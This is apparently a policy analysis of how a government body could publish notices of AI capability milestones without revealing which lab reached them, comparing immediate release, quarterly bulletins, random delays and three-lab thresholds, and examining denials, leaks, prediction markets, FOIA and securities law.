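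It is harder to match a milestone to a lab when several labs release models close together, as xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic did within two days in September. But the body can't count on such a week, and waiting for one would add another delay of unknown length.

### How far apart the leading labs are

If the leading labs reached every milestone within days of each other, a short wait would hide which lab was first. The best public evidence on the gaps between labs is Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The table shows when each lab first released a model above each of three scores in 2026.

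| Score | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Days from first lab to third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 155 | February 5 | February 5 | February 19 | 14 |
| 156 | March 5 | April 16 | February 19 | 56 |
| 158 | April 23 | by June | September 30, to partners | about 160 |

Meta passed 155 on April 8, two months after the first two labs. The last row is approximate because it compares OpenAI's score from May with Google's from October, and Epoch AI revises its scores. For example, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave OpenAI's model 166 points, but Epoch AI had revised the score to 169 by October.

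Moving the threshold by one point changed which lab came first, and moving it by three made the wait for a third lab about 11 times as long. The error ranges on these scores are around 11 points wide, so the index can't be used to determine the order in which labs reached the threshold. A publishing body that sets a threshold today has little idea whether three labs will reach it within two weeks or take five months.

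Which lab leads also depends on the skill. Lee found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led in mathematics, with a record score of 170, but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, where it scored 164 to Fable's 167. These are all release dates, and the gaps between the labs' internal models could be longer or shorter.

Foreign labs wouldn't shorten the wait much. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average and never by less than four, according to Epoch AI.

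### How much changes during a wait

A notice about a model soon goes out of date because labs release new models so often. A tracker quoted by R&D World (2026) put the median gap between a leading lab's frontier releases at 49 days in early 2026, down from about 170 in 2023. The pace has since risen. A Chinese technology report, 新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), counted eight flagship models from Anthropic and six from OpenAI between the start of the year and September 22. Anthropic's average interval fell from 46 days in the first half of the year to 26 in the second. OpenAI's six releases work out at one every 44 days.

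Models also lose the lead quickly. OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year, but the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median lead has lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Customers switch models about as quickly. *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reports that models on the developer platform Vercel have a half-life of six weeks.

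A doubling time is how long a measure of capability takes to double. The usual measure is METR's time horizon, which here means how long people take to do tasks that a model is predicted to complete with a 50% success rate. The model usually finishes them much faster.

In August, Fist and colleagues put the doubling time for software engineering at roughly seven months, citing METR's January figures. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which reports on an MIT Technology Review article, gives four months for METR's original plot. The longer figure probably gives more weight to the slower early years. Kinniment and colleagues updated the plot in November with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models did worse when the work needed judgment. For example, when models designed new AI evaluations, the METR staff who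 scored them found none useful. A milestone that includes choosing research directions may therefore be further off than the doubling time suggests.

The estimated doubling time is more reliable than the estimated horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. A systematic error in those times could put the horizons off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

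Doubling task length doesn't always increase difficulty by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Frontier models are well past the easier range, which ended at about 30 minutes, so each doubling now probably represents a substantial gain.

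In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) objects that none of this describes real work. Using data from inside OpenAI and Google, Naam found that horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long as the tasks the companies' models completed with 80 percent reliability. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. If Naam is right, a delay does less harm than the doubling times imply.

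Other evidence suggests a greater drawback to waiting. Epoch AI's index has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, up from 8 before that. METR found that the pace at Anthropic had doubled, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) dates that change to October 2025. In August, Fist and colleagues saw no recent speedup in Epoch AI's index. But *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, above the earlier trend.

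### Publishing at once

Even without a deliberate delay, a notice would take a week or two to publish. METR needs at least that long to measure a model's time horizon, partly because an unreleased model requires special access controls and the software connection to it often needs debugging. A publishing body that checks a lab's report before announcing it would have to do similar work.

Publishing a milestone immediately gives the public the most current information but protects the lab's identity the least, because readers can compare the exact date with each lab's recent activity.

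### Waiting for three labs

Suppose four labs reach a milestone on days 0, 60, 130 and 200. The body would publish on day 130, when the third lab reaches the milestone, under the three-respondent minimum that many statistical agencies use.

| Measure | Rate | Change over 130 days |
|---|---|---|
| Task length | doubles every seven months | 1.5 times as long |
| Task length | doubles every four months | 2.1 times as long |
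| Epoch AI's index | 15 points a year | about 5 points |
| Anthropic's flagship models | one every 26 days | 5 new models |
| OpenAI's flagship models | one every 44 days | about 3 new models |
| A model's traffic, if it halves every six weeks | | about 12 percent left |

By day 130, the first lab would probably have released the model or replaced it. For example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on May 28. A notice 130 days later would have come out on October 5, after Anthropic had released Opus 5 in July and Opus 5.5 in September. The public could have been using the model for months before the government confirmed what it could do.

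Open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. The notice would therefore come out about when a comparable model became available to everyone, including people the lab would have refused as customers.

Even if the body waits for three labs to report reaching the milestone, publishing on the day the third one reports gives a clue to which lab it was. A reader who notices that Google finished a model that week will conclude that Google has just reached the milestone and that two other labs reached it earlier. The body could avoid this by holding the notice until a date set in advance, but that would make the wait even longer.

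The rule also lets the first lab's competitors control when the public finds out. If the lab that would have been third pauses its training for safety reasons, the notice is delayed until day 200, by which time task length would have grown 1.9 or 3.1 times. A competitor could also delay the notice by testing its model slowly. If only two labs ever reach the milestone, the public never hears about it.

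### Issuing bulletins on fixed dates

A publishing body could instead issue a bulletin every quarter, whether or not a lab had reported anything. The text would be the same each time except for one phrase:

> As of March 31, [no U.S. lab has / at least one U.S. lab has] reported a model that meets the government's definition of automated AI research.

If a lab is equally likely to reach a milestone on any day, the average wait for a quarterly bulletin is about 46 days and the longest is 91, plus a week or two for checking. The bulletin has to come out even when there is nothing to report. Otherwise, its publication would reveal that a milestone had been reached, and readers would look at what had happened just before to work out which lab it was.

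Readers learn only which quarter the milestone fell in. In the example, they put the chance of a notice in that month at 30 percent if lab A was the source and 10 percent if another lab was. Suppose that for each of the other two months in the quarter, they would have put it at 9 percent for lab A and 15 percent for another lab. The totals for the quarter are 48 and 40 percent, so the date favors lab A by a factor of 1.2 instead of 3. The probability that lab A was the source rises from 45 to 49.5 percent, just below the 50 percent limit.

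That result depends on readers having only a rough idea of when each lab might qualify. Suppose a well-connected reporter knows that lab A could have qualified on one date and lab B only 60 days later. A quarterly bulletin would fall between those dates about two-thirds of the time, ruling out one of the labs. A monthly bulletin would always fall between them. A body can choose the interval by deciding which readers it wants to hide the lab's name from, though it has already had to give up on hiding it from rivals.

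The cutoff date creates a smaller problem. A lab about to qualify in late March could delay its final test until April and gain three months of secrecy. The law could limit this by requiring all labs to test their strongest internal models on the same day each month. It shouldn't tie the tests to product releases, because staff are already rushed then and release schedules differ from lab to lab.

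The body would also have to avoid publishing between bulletins. An extra notice in mid-May would reveal a precise date and that officials thought the matter too urgent to wait until the end of June.

### Adding a random delay

A random delay looks more rigorous because it borrows from differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits how much a published result can change a reader's odds. For a date, the guarantee means that the body must be at most a chosen number of times as likely to publish any given date if one lab was the source as it would be if another was.

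The standard way to achieve this is Laplace noise. The body adds a random number of days to the true date, or subtracts them, and small changes are more likely than large ones. If the labs' possible dates are Δ days apart and the noise has a scale of b days, then for every date t:

P(t | lab A) ÷ P(t | lab B) ≤ e^(Δ ÷ b)

The scale b is also the average error in the published date. If the dates are 60 days apart and the scale is 120 days, the limit is e^0.5, or 1.65. A reader who thought A and B equally likely could end up at most 62 percent sure that it was A.

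| Average error | Largest change in the odds | Lab A's highest probability, from a start of 45% |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 2.72 times | 69% |
| 120 days | 1.65 times | 57% |
| 300 days | 1.22 times | 50% |

The table assumes that the other three labs' dates are all 60 days from A's. To keep A within the 50 percent limit, the body would have to accept an average error of about ten months.

The protection also weakens with each notice. If the same lab leads on two milestones, with the same 60-day gap each time, a reader can combine the two clues to change the odds by a factor of up to 2.72. After five milestones the limit is a factor of about 12, which would identify almost any lab.

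Random noise can only delay a live notice, because the body can't announce a milestone before a lab has reached it. Laplace noise would move the date earlier half the time.

The one-sided version of Laplace noise is an exponential delay, in which short waits are the most likely and very long ones are rare. Suppose the delay averages 120 days, lab A could have qualified on day 0 and lab B only on day 60. If A is the source, the chance that the notice comes out before day 60 is:

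1 − e^(−60 ÷ 120) = 39 percent

A reader who sees a notice on day 40 knows it can't be about B. A notice after day 60 shifts the odds toward B by a factor of 1.65, whichever lab was the source. The guarantee therefore fails completely in 39 percent of cases where A was first. Designers of differentially private systems sometimes tolerate a small chance of failure, but normally want it far below 1 percent.

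Adding a minimum wait of 60 days wouldn't help if readers knew about it. A's notice could then come out from day 60 and B's from day 120, which leaves the same 60-day window in which only A is possible. A longer average delay would help, but it would have to exceed three years to cut the chance that A's notice falls in that window from 39 percent to 5. Even with a 120-day average, about one delay in twenty would last nearly a year or longer.

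A random delay of 0 to 240 days, with each length equally likely, works better and has the same 120-day average. The publication date has a 25 percent chance of ruling out A or B, and otherwise leaves the odds between them unchanged. But if the labs' dates fall at random within the cycle, a bulletin every 240 days has the same average wait and the same 25 percent risk, so the random delay protects the labs no better than a fixed schedule.

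Choosing the delay at random would also make the publishing body harder to trust, because officials who wanted to keep bad news out of an election campaign could hold it back and claim that the draw had set the date. An outside auditor could make the draws and publish them later, but a fixed calendar would make that check unnecessary.

| Schedule | Wait after the first lab qualifies | Growth in task length over that wait, for doubling times of seven and four months | What the date can still reveal |
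|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | about 2 weeks | 1.05 and 1.08 times | which lab had just finished a model |
| Quarterly bulletin | 46 days on average, 91 at most | 1.2 and 1.3 times | which labs were close in that quarter |
| Random delay | 120 days on average, no maximum if exponential | 1.5 and 2.0 times | that some labs could not have qualified in time |
| Three labs | 130 days in the example | 1.5 and 2.1 times | when the third lab qualified |

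The quarterly bulletin is the best of the four for most public notices. It hides the exact date from anyone who isn't following the labs closely, and the wait has a known maximum. If doubling times fall much below four months, the body should move to monthly bulletins and tell the labs that they will get less protection.

### How much delay each use can tolerate

When a milestone calls for an emergency response, publication can wait days at most. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 major organizations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. A 130-day delay would have moved the April announcement to August or September, too late to plan for June's extra patches.

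If a government waited half a year to publish a milestone, its warning would reach defenders at about the same time as attackers got an open-weight model with the same capability. In October, Mantell and Stewart estimated that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind the leading closed models in cybersecurity. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

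Automated research could make delays far more harmful. Fist and colleagues consider a scenario in which jumps as large as the one Mythos made in cybersecurity happen every week or even every day. At one a week, 18 would happen during a 130-day wait. They don't predict this scenario but present it as one of the most concerning possibilities, and it is also when the public would most need a notice about automated research.

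Lawmakers can usually wait a few months to learn of a milestone. The FRONTIER Act spent the summer in committee, and its progress would probably have been the same if they had learned of one in September instead of July. But a longer delay can mislead lawmakers, who might read in October about an ability from May and write rules for systems that the labs have already replaced. Each bulletin should therefore give the end date of the period it covers and note that labs may have developed newer systems since then.

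A publishing body can wait years to release a historical record. The Federal Reserve names some of its borrowers after two years, and the body could do the same with labs. By then, task length would have grown 11-fold if it doubled every seven months, or 64-fold if it doubled every four, so the name would be of little use to competitors. Historians could still work out whether the government had known about a capability when it made a decision. The body could also add Laplace noise to the dates, because they would all be in the past, but dates wrong by four months on average would make it hard to trace who knew what and when.

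### Briefing officials before the public

Because a quarterly bulletin is too slow for emergencies, the body could tell officials immediately and the public on the next scheduled date. Part of this system already exists. Under a June 2 executive order, the government asks developers to let it use certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, according to R&D World. Participation is voluntary, and a classified test of cyber ability determines which models are covered. Fist and colleagues want CAISI to advise senior officials directly, which would give it a way to report other kinds of milestones.

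The officials who protect model weights or coordinate software patches would need the lab's name. Others, such as those planning for effects on employment, could work from the same statement that the public will eventually read, which omits the name. Giving them only that statement would limit the damage from leaks. If each person who knows the name has a 1 percent chance of leaking it before the bulletin, the chance of at least one leak is 26 percent with 30 people and 63 percent with 100.

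Officials can also reveal the lab through their actions. A sudden visit to one company's headquarters or new guards at one data center would be strong evidence of the lab's identity to a reporter who later read the bulletin. Regular meetings with every lab and security improvements at all of them would make the lab somewhat harder to identify.

Briefing officials before the public partly recreates the situation that worried Ball and Kokotajlo, in which a few senior people know about a powerful system and the public doesn't. A 91-day delay is easier to defend than an open-ended one. The law should fix the date of the bulletin and not let the briefed officials postpone it, because they will often have reasons to want more time.

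The publishing body will sometimes need the power to publish sooner, for example if thieves have copied the model and the public has to take precautions. An emergency notice would be unscheduled, and people would immediately try to identify the lab involved. The body should use this power only when it is prepared to name the lab.

The body should keep to its publication calendar rather than release the notice as soon as the lab puts the model on sale. If the notice appeared within a day of the product launch, readers would know at once which lab it was about. The lab can still announce the milestone itself at the launch if it wants to.

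## Denials, leaks and markets after publication

Whatever date the publishing body chooses, reporters will ask every candidate lab that day whether it reached the milestone. The labs' answers, and their refusals to answer, can reveal which lab it was even if the notice contains no clues.

### Why denials can single out the lab that stays silent

In the example with labs A, B, C and D, readers who have seen the notice and its date put the odds that each lab is the source at 71, 16, 11 and 3 percent, respectively. Suppose A is the source and says nothing, while the other labs truthfully deny it. Readers rule out each lab that denies it and rescale the remaining odds.

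| Labs that have denied it | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 16% | 11% | 3% |
| B | 84% | 0% | 13% | 3% |
| B and C | 96% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| B, C and D | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Economists call this process unraveling. Sanford Grossman published a version of the argument in 1981, as did Milgrom (1981) in *Good News and Bad News*. In Milgrom's example, a salesman can withhold facts about a product but can't misstate them. The buyer knows he would mention anything favorable, and so assumes that whatever is missing is bad. Sellers of the best products therefore speak up to avoid looking average. That makes the sellers who stay silent look worse, so the next-best speak up too, until only the worst have nothing to gain by talking. Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism" and proves that the salesman's best response is to disclose everything relevant.

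A lab that wants to avoid theft and congressional scrutiny has a reason to say so if it didn't reach the milestone, just as a salesman has a reason to share good news about his product. If every other lab issues a denial, readers can infer that the silent lab reached it. This inference holds as long as labs lose nothing by denying, readers believe the denials, and readers know that the silent lab could have answered.

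Readers have some reason to believe a company's denial. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a case about a company that had denied merger talks, the Supreme Court treated such denials as potential securities fraud but said "no comment" is generally equivalent to silence. Lawyers for the lab that reached the milestone would therefore let it decline to answer but not lie. The same antifraud rule covers sales of unlisted shares, so it applies to OpenAI too.

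### Why a lab might not deny it

A lab that denies reaching the milestone admits that a competitor got there first. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that OpenAI was seeking up to $20 billion from investors, having lowered its target after weaker interest than expected. A company in that position would be reluctant to announce that another lab had automated AI research. Denials would be most damaging for the closest competitors, and theirs would also reveal the most. Lab D could deny it without embarrassment, but that would only raise the probability that it was Lab A from 71 to 73 percent.

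Bond and Zeng (2018) argue that silence can also be safest when a speaker doesn't know what the audience wants to hear. A lab's audience includes investors who would reward it for being first and lawmakers who might want to shut the project down.

These reasons are weaker for a lab that readers wrongly suspect. If C is the source, readers still put the probability that it was A at 71 percent, and A faces the trouble that comes with that suspicion. If A denies it, the probability that B is the source rises to 55 percent and the probability that C is rises from 11 to 36 percent, although neither lab has commented.

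A lab may also not know whether it has reached the milestone. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, used this kind of uncertainty to explain why managers keep quiet about facts that would move their company's share price. If some managers have no news, investors can't treat every silence as bad news, so managers with bad news can stay silent and pass for managers who have no news.

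In the example, suppose each lab other than A has a 30 percent chance of saying nothing because it hasn't finished its tests. All three then deny reaching the milestone only 34 percent of the time. But A's protection depends on which other lab also stays silent. The probability that A reached the milestone is 82 percent if that is only B, and 96 percent if it is only D. Requiring every lab to test its strongest model on the same day each month would remove even this protection, because readers would know that each lab knew its results.

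How much readers infer from silence also depends on who they are. In an experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, one player could reveal information to another or withhold it. Many receivers weren't skeptical enough when the sender withheld it, unless they got repeated feedback. The general public would probably make the same mistake after a first notice, but reporters and investors have more practice at interpreting silence. *No disclosure*, a conference abstract, notes that investors react badly when managers refuse to answer questions on conference calls, but suggests that they may not when there is credible evidence that an answer would help competitors. A published policy of refusing all such questions would provide such evidence.

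### Whether an agreement to neither confirm nor deny would hold

All the labs could agree in advance to give the same answer to any question about a notice. The U.S. Navy has long refused to confirm or deny that particular ships carry nuclear weapons. That answer protects the ships that carry them because the Navy also gives it about ships that don't. The policy can cause problems, as in 1985, when New Zealand turned away an American destroyer because of it.

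If all four labs decline to answer, and would have done so whichever was the source, the probabilities stay at 71, 16, 11 and 3 percent. They can change if some labs normally answer more often than others. Suppose A answers nine in ten questions about its progress when it has nothing to hide, B answers one in ten, and either would decline if it were the source. If both decline, the odds of A relative to B are multiplied by nine.

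The agreement therefore has to start before the first notice. If a company states every quarter that it has not automated its research, and then drops the sentence, it has effectively announced the milestone. Some internet companies do this deliberately to tell customers about secret government orders, a practice known as a warrant canary. A lab's regular risk reports could have the same effect by accident. The agreement would have to let labs keep publishing those reports but bar them from stating whether any model meets the government's definition.

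The lab that reached a milestone may want the credit. Claiming it gives up only that lab's own anonymity, so the publishing body has little reason to forbid it. However, if a lab usually claims its milestones, its silence suggests that another lab was responsible. Suppose A would claim a milestone within a week 80 percent of the time, and each of the others 20 percent of the time. After a week without a claim, the probability that A reached the milestone falls from 71 to 38 percent, while B's rises to 34 percent and C's to 23 percent. If another lab had reached it and wanted to stay anonymous, that lab would lose some of the cover that A had provided.

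Denials do more damage because they expose another lab. Each leading lab has a reason not to issue them, since it may reach the next milestone and need its competitors to keep quiet. The body could strengthen that incentive by withdrawing anonymity from any lab that issues a denial, but this would not deter a lab that would have claimed its own milestones anyway. The agreement is therefore most likely to fail if readers wrongly suspect a leading lab that likes publicity of reaching a dangerous milestone.

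A law against truthful denials would probably face a First Amendment challenge, so the body should make silence a condition of anonymous reporting. It should sign a separate agreement with each lab, because competitors who agree among themselves to withhold information may face antitrust problems.

### Leaks from staff and officials

When OpenAI filed confidentially for a share offering in June, it announced the filing itself, saying it expected it to leak (Associated Press, *‘We expect it to leak so we’re just announcing it’*, Fortune, 2026). A lab that submits a milestone report might also announce it for that reason.

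Even an uncertain leak can do harm. Suppose an anonymous tip names lab C, and readers think such tips are right 80 percent of the time and otherwise name one of the other labs at random. For those readers, the tip multiplies the odds of C against each other lab by 12, which raises the probability that C reached the milestone from 11 to 59 percent. A second, independent tip of the same quality would raise it to 94 percent.

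Schaefer (2022) extended Dye's model to include leaks and found that a higher chance of a leak makes secrets harder to keep, but also gives managers more to gain by staying silent, because investors are more reassured when nothing comes out. Similarly, if readers think that labs leak constantly, a lab that goes a few months without a leak will look as if it has nothing to hide.

Employees can leak information without talking to anyone, by betting on prediction markets. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* describes a Wired report that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential information on these markets. According to Briefly's *OpenAI Fires an Employee for Prediction Market Insider Trading*, the data company Unusual Whales used account age, trading history and bet size to flag 77 positions in 60 accounts as suspected insider trades around OpenAI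 events since March 2023. Anyone could apply the same method to bets placed just before a government bulletin.

In a case involving Google, outsiders suspected where a trader's information came from before the authorities brought charges. *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, alleges that a software engineer used confidential company data to make more than $1.2 million on Polymarket. The bets concerned search results, not AI. According to Insurance Journal's *Google Engineer Charged With Insider Trading on Polymarket* (2026), users on X and Discord had already speculated that the account, "AlphaRaccoon", belonged to a Google insider. Prosecutors have also charged an Army sergeant in a separate insider trading case, and *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets* (Landymore, 2026) describes insider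 bets as exposing military information.

A bet on which lab a notice describes needs a way to settle, and the publishing body would provide one by promising to release the name after two years. The body should ask exchanges not to list such contracts, though offshore markets might list them anyway.

Federal officials who disclose a company's confidential information lose their jobs and can be imprisoned for up to a year. Members of Congress are harder to deter, because the Constitution protects what they say in debate. If Commerce gave ten congressional leaders the lab's name, as the AI Incident Reporting Act would allow in an emergency, any of them could say it on the House or Senate floor without facing prosecution.

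### Requests for the underlying records

Reporters can also request the lab's report under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), but Exemption 4 of the act lets federal agencies withhold trade secrets and companies' confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. A milestone report would probably qualify, but the government would have little argument for withholding the lab's name if the lab claimed the milestone at a product launch.

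Under Exemption 4, the agency still has to release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the confidential material, and even a heavily redacted page may show a date or a distinctive layout. Officials' calendars, travel records and scheduling emails are a bigger problem, because the agency created them. A calendar entry for a long meeting with one company the week before a cutoff date might be enough for a reporter to identify the lab.

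Someone could file five public records requests, each for a different lab's milestone reports. If the agency answered "no records" to four and refused the fifth, it would reveal which lab had reported the milestone. Agencies can avoid this by refusing to confirm or deny that any records exist, a reply that courts accepted in the 1970s in a case about the CIA's ship *Glomar Explorer*. The agency would have to give that reply about every lab from the start, including labs that had never reported anything.

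Recent AI laws and bills offer firmer protection, but for other kinds of reports. SB 53 (text on Counsel Stack) exempts three kinds of documents from California's public records law: reports of critical safety incidents, developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and certain reports by employees. Officials may share the incident and employee reports with the legislature, the governor, state agencies and the federal government, but must first consider trade secrets and security. The state must restrict the internal-use assessments to staff with a specific need to know.

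The FRONTIER Act, one of the two U.S. House bills, exempts assessment reports and their supporting materials from FOIA and sets up a confidential channel for incident reports. The AI Incident Reporting Act has its own exemption.

A voluntary milestone report to CAISI would fall outside all of these and would have to rely mainly on Exemption 4. Any clause Congress writes on milestone notices should exempt the reports and any agency record that would reveal who sent them. The clause must also cite FOIA's provision on statutory exemptions, as any such exemption passed since 2009 must.

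### What securities law requires of listed labs

Four of the five likely candidates are now publicly traded or belong to a company that is.

| Candidate | Shares that investors could trade |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | its own, on Nasdaq since November 19, 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet |
| Meta | Meta |
| xAI | SpaceX, which went public in June 2026 |
| OpenAI | none of its own, but Microsoft owns a stake |

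The dates for Anthropic and SpaceX come from CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Sam Altman said in September that OpenAI wouldn't rush to go public (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*), and the company now expects to do so in the first half of 2027.

Information is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Courts weigh the probability of an uncertain event against its size. Anthropic sells little besides AI, so automating most of its research would almost certainly be material. This would be less clear for Alphabet or SpaceX, which have other large businesses.

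U.S. law doesn't generally require a company to announce material information immediately, but it does forbid leaving investors with a misleading statement. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Alphabet for describing a risk as a possibility when it had already happened. Anthropic said in its share-offering filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. If it then did, its lawyers would probably want the next quarterly report to say so, and readers could match that report to the government's bulletin.

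Under Regulation FD, if an executive of a listed company tells an analyst or fund manager something material, the company has to tell the public too, at the same time if the disclosure was intentional and promptly if it was a slip. The rule doesn't cover confidential reports to a government office, so a listed lab can take part in the scheme. It also doesn't cover ordinary conversations with reporters, so an executive could tell a newspaper "it wasn't us" without breaking the rule, but might break it by privately telling an investor the same thing. OpenAI doesn't yet have to follow Regulation FD and can talk to investors more freely.

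Stock exchange rules could conflict with an agreement to neither confirm nor deny. Nasdaq can require a company to make a clear public announcement if rumors or unusual trading suggest that investors have learned of undisclosed developments. Before publication, the publishing body should agree with the exchanges and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on how listed labs may respond.

Insider trading law creates a less obvious clue, a ban on trading by the lab's staff. Employees who know a material secret may not trade until it is public. An anonymous notice publishes the milestone but not the company's name, which its staff still know. A cautious company would therefore stop them from trading until its name came out or the news no longer mattered, which could take months.

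Such a ban is hard to hide. *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026) reported that Anthropic's staff could sell 10 percent of their shares on the first day of trading, so thousands of people might notice if the company suddenly closed its trading window. Executives also have to report their trades to the SEC, normally within two business days, and outsiders could notice if those reports stopped. Companies can reduce this risk if executives sell only under plans they set up well in advance.

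Staff at unlisted labs face legal risks too. Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026) lists the charges in the Google case as commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. None of these requires the employer to have listed shares.

### How share prices could point to the lab

Investors will start trading on their guesses as soon as the notice appears. Suppose everyone agrees that being the source is worth a 10 percent rise in a lab's shares, and that losing the race costs 2 percent. If p is the probability that a lab is the source, its expected price change in percent is:

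10p − 2(1 − p) = 12p − 2

If p is 71 percent, A's shares should rise about 6.5 percent and B's should barely move. If A's shares rise 9.5 percent instead, a reader can solve the equation for p and get 96 percent, which may mean that someone who knows more than the public has been buying them.

Real prices are much harder to interpret. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and fell about 15 percent, to near $95, by mid-afternoon without any milestone. If A's shares often move 5 percent in a day, a reader can learn very little from the difference between 6.5 and 9.5 percent. Alphabet's other businesses would dilute the effect on its shares, which could rise after either company's success because Alphabet has invested in Anthropic. OpenAI has no share price, but if the shares of every listed lab fell and Microsoft's rose, traders would quickly suspect OpenAI.

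The labs' reactions to falling prices could give further clues about which one reached the milestone. *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements* (Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer, 2010) shows in a model that bad market news can prompt firms to release information immediately. Labs that lose value after a notice might rush out impressive results of their own, while the lab that reached the milestone would have less need to.

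U.S. agencies have long released figures that move markets. The Labor Department publishes its jobs report at 8:30 a.m. on a date announced far in advance. The Agriculture Department tightened its controls after a 1905 scandal over leaked cotton figures, and it now finishes its main crop reports in a guarded area where staff can't communicate with the outside. A quarterly bulletin would already have a fixed date. The publishing body could also release it to everyone at once on a public website and bar officials from commenting early. It should publish the bulletin after U.S. markets close, so that investors have the evening to read it. Late trading would continue, but with fewer buyers and sellers.

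These measures mainly stop people with early access from trading before everyone else, which also keeps their trades from revealing the lab's name before publication. They don't prevent a price reaction. Listed companies hold earnings calls a few weeks after each quarterly bulletin, and analysts will ask the same question the reporters did.

### How repeated notices add up

Several notices together may identify a lab even if no single notice does. If three notices concern the same lab, and each contains an independent clue that favors lab A over lab B by two to one, the combined odds are 2 × 2 × 2, or eight to one, in favor of lab A.

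| Notices about the same lab | Odds of A over B, if they start level | A's probability, from a start of 45% among four labs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 62% |
| 2 | 4 to 1 | 77% |
| 3 | 8 to 1 | 87% |

The last column assumes that each clue favors A over C and D by the same factor. To keep A within the 50 percent limit, the combined clues can favor it by a factor of at most 1.22. Across three notices, that is a factor of about 1.07 each, which is too small for any panel to measure reliably. The body should therefore test each new draft together with all the earlier notices.

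A fixed label such as "Lab 1" would tell readers which notices are about the same lab, which they need to know to multiply the odds in full. It would also make denials reveal more, because a lab that ruled itself out of one notice would rule itself out of every notice with that label. And if an official accidentally revealed the name behind one notice, everyone would learn the full history of what that lab had achieved and when.

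The body should leave labels out so that a leak about one notice would prove nothing about the others. Readers will still suspect that the leader on one milestone is also the leader on the next, so they will be able to combine some clues across notices. Without labels, however, the notices wouldn't show the public whether a single lab was reaching every milestone first, which is the kind of concentrated power that Ball and Kokotajlo wanted voters to know about.

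## Testing three existing reports that withhold names

No government seems to have issued an anonymous milestone notice yet, but officials already withhold names in other reports. Britain's AI Security Institute has published test results for unnamed AI models, California will soon summarize safety incidents at unnamed labs, and the Federal Reserve withholds the names of banks that have recently borrowed from it. For each report, we can ask which names are possible, what readers know from other sources, which details officials keep vague, and whether the names become public.

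### Britain's tests of unnamed models

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) summarizes two years of tests of more than 30 frontier models on skills such as hacking, laboratory science and autonomous software work. Until then, the institute had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute wanted to show general trends rather than "benchmark or compare specific models or developers", so the report names neither.

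The trend charts plot each model at its public release date, with a line that steps up whenever a model beats the previous best result. Readers can therefore see roughly when each record-setting model came out and how well it did, which is most of what they need to look up its name. Notes on the charts also give the quarter in which models first reached several milestones.

Readers can use other official publications to narrow down which lab a report describes. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, published in November 2024, covers a joint test of a named model by the British institute and its U.S. counterpart. In 2026, the British AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* included a similar cyber chart with the names on it.

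| First in the cyber tests | Date in the Trends Report | Clue from elsewhere | Likely model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages above 20% on tasks for non-experts | fourth quarter of 2022 | the named chart starts in November 2022 with GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| Averages above 20% on apprentice tasks | fourth quarter of 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on October 22, scored 36% in the joint test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet or OpenAI's o1 |
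| Completes an expert-level task | second quarter of 2025 | the institute later wrote that no model could do this before April 2025 | OpenAI's o3, released on April 16 |

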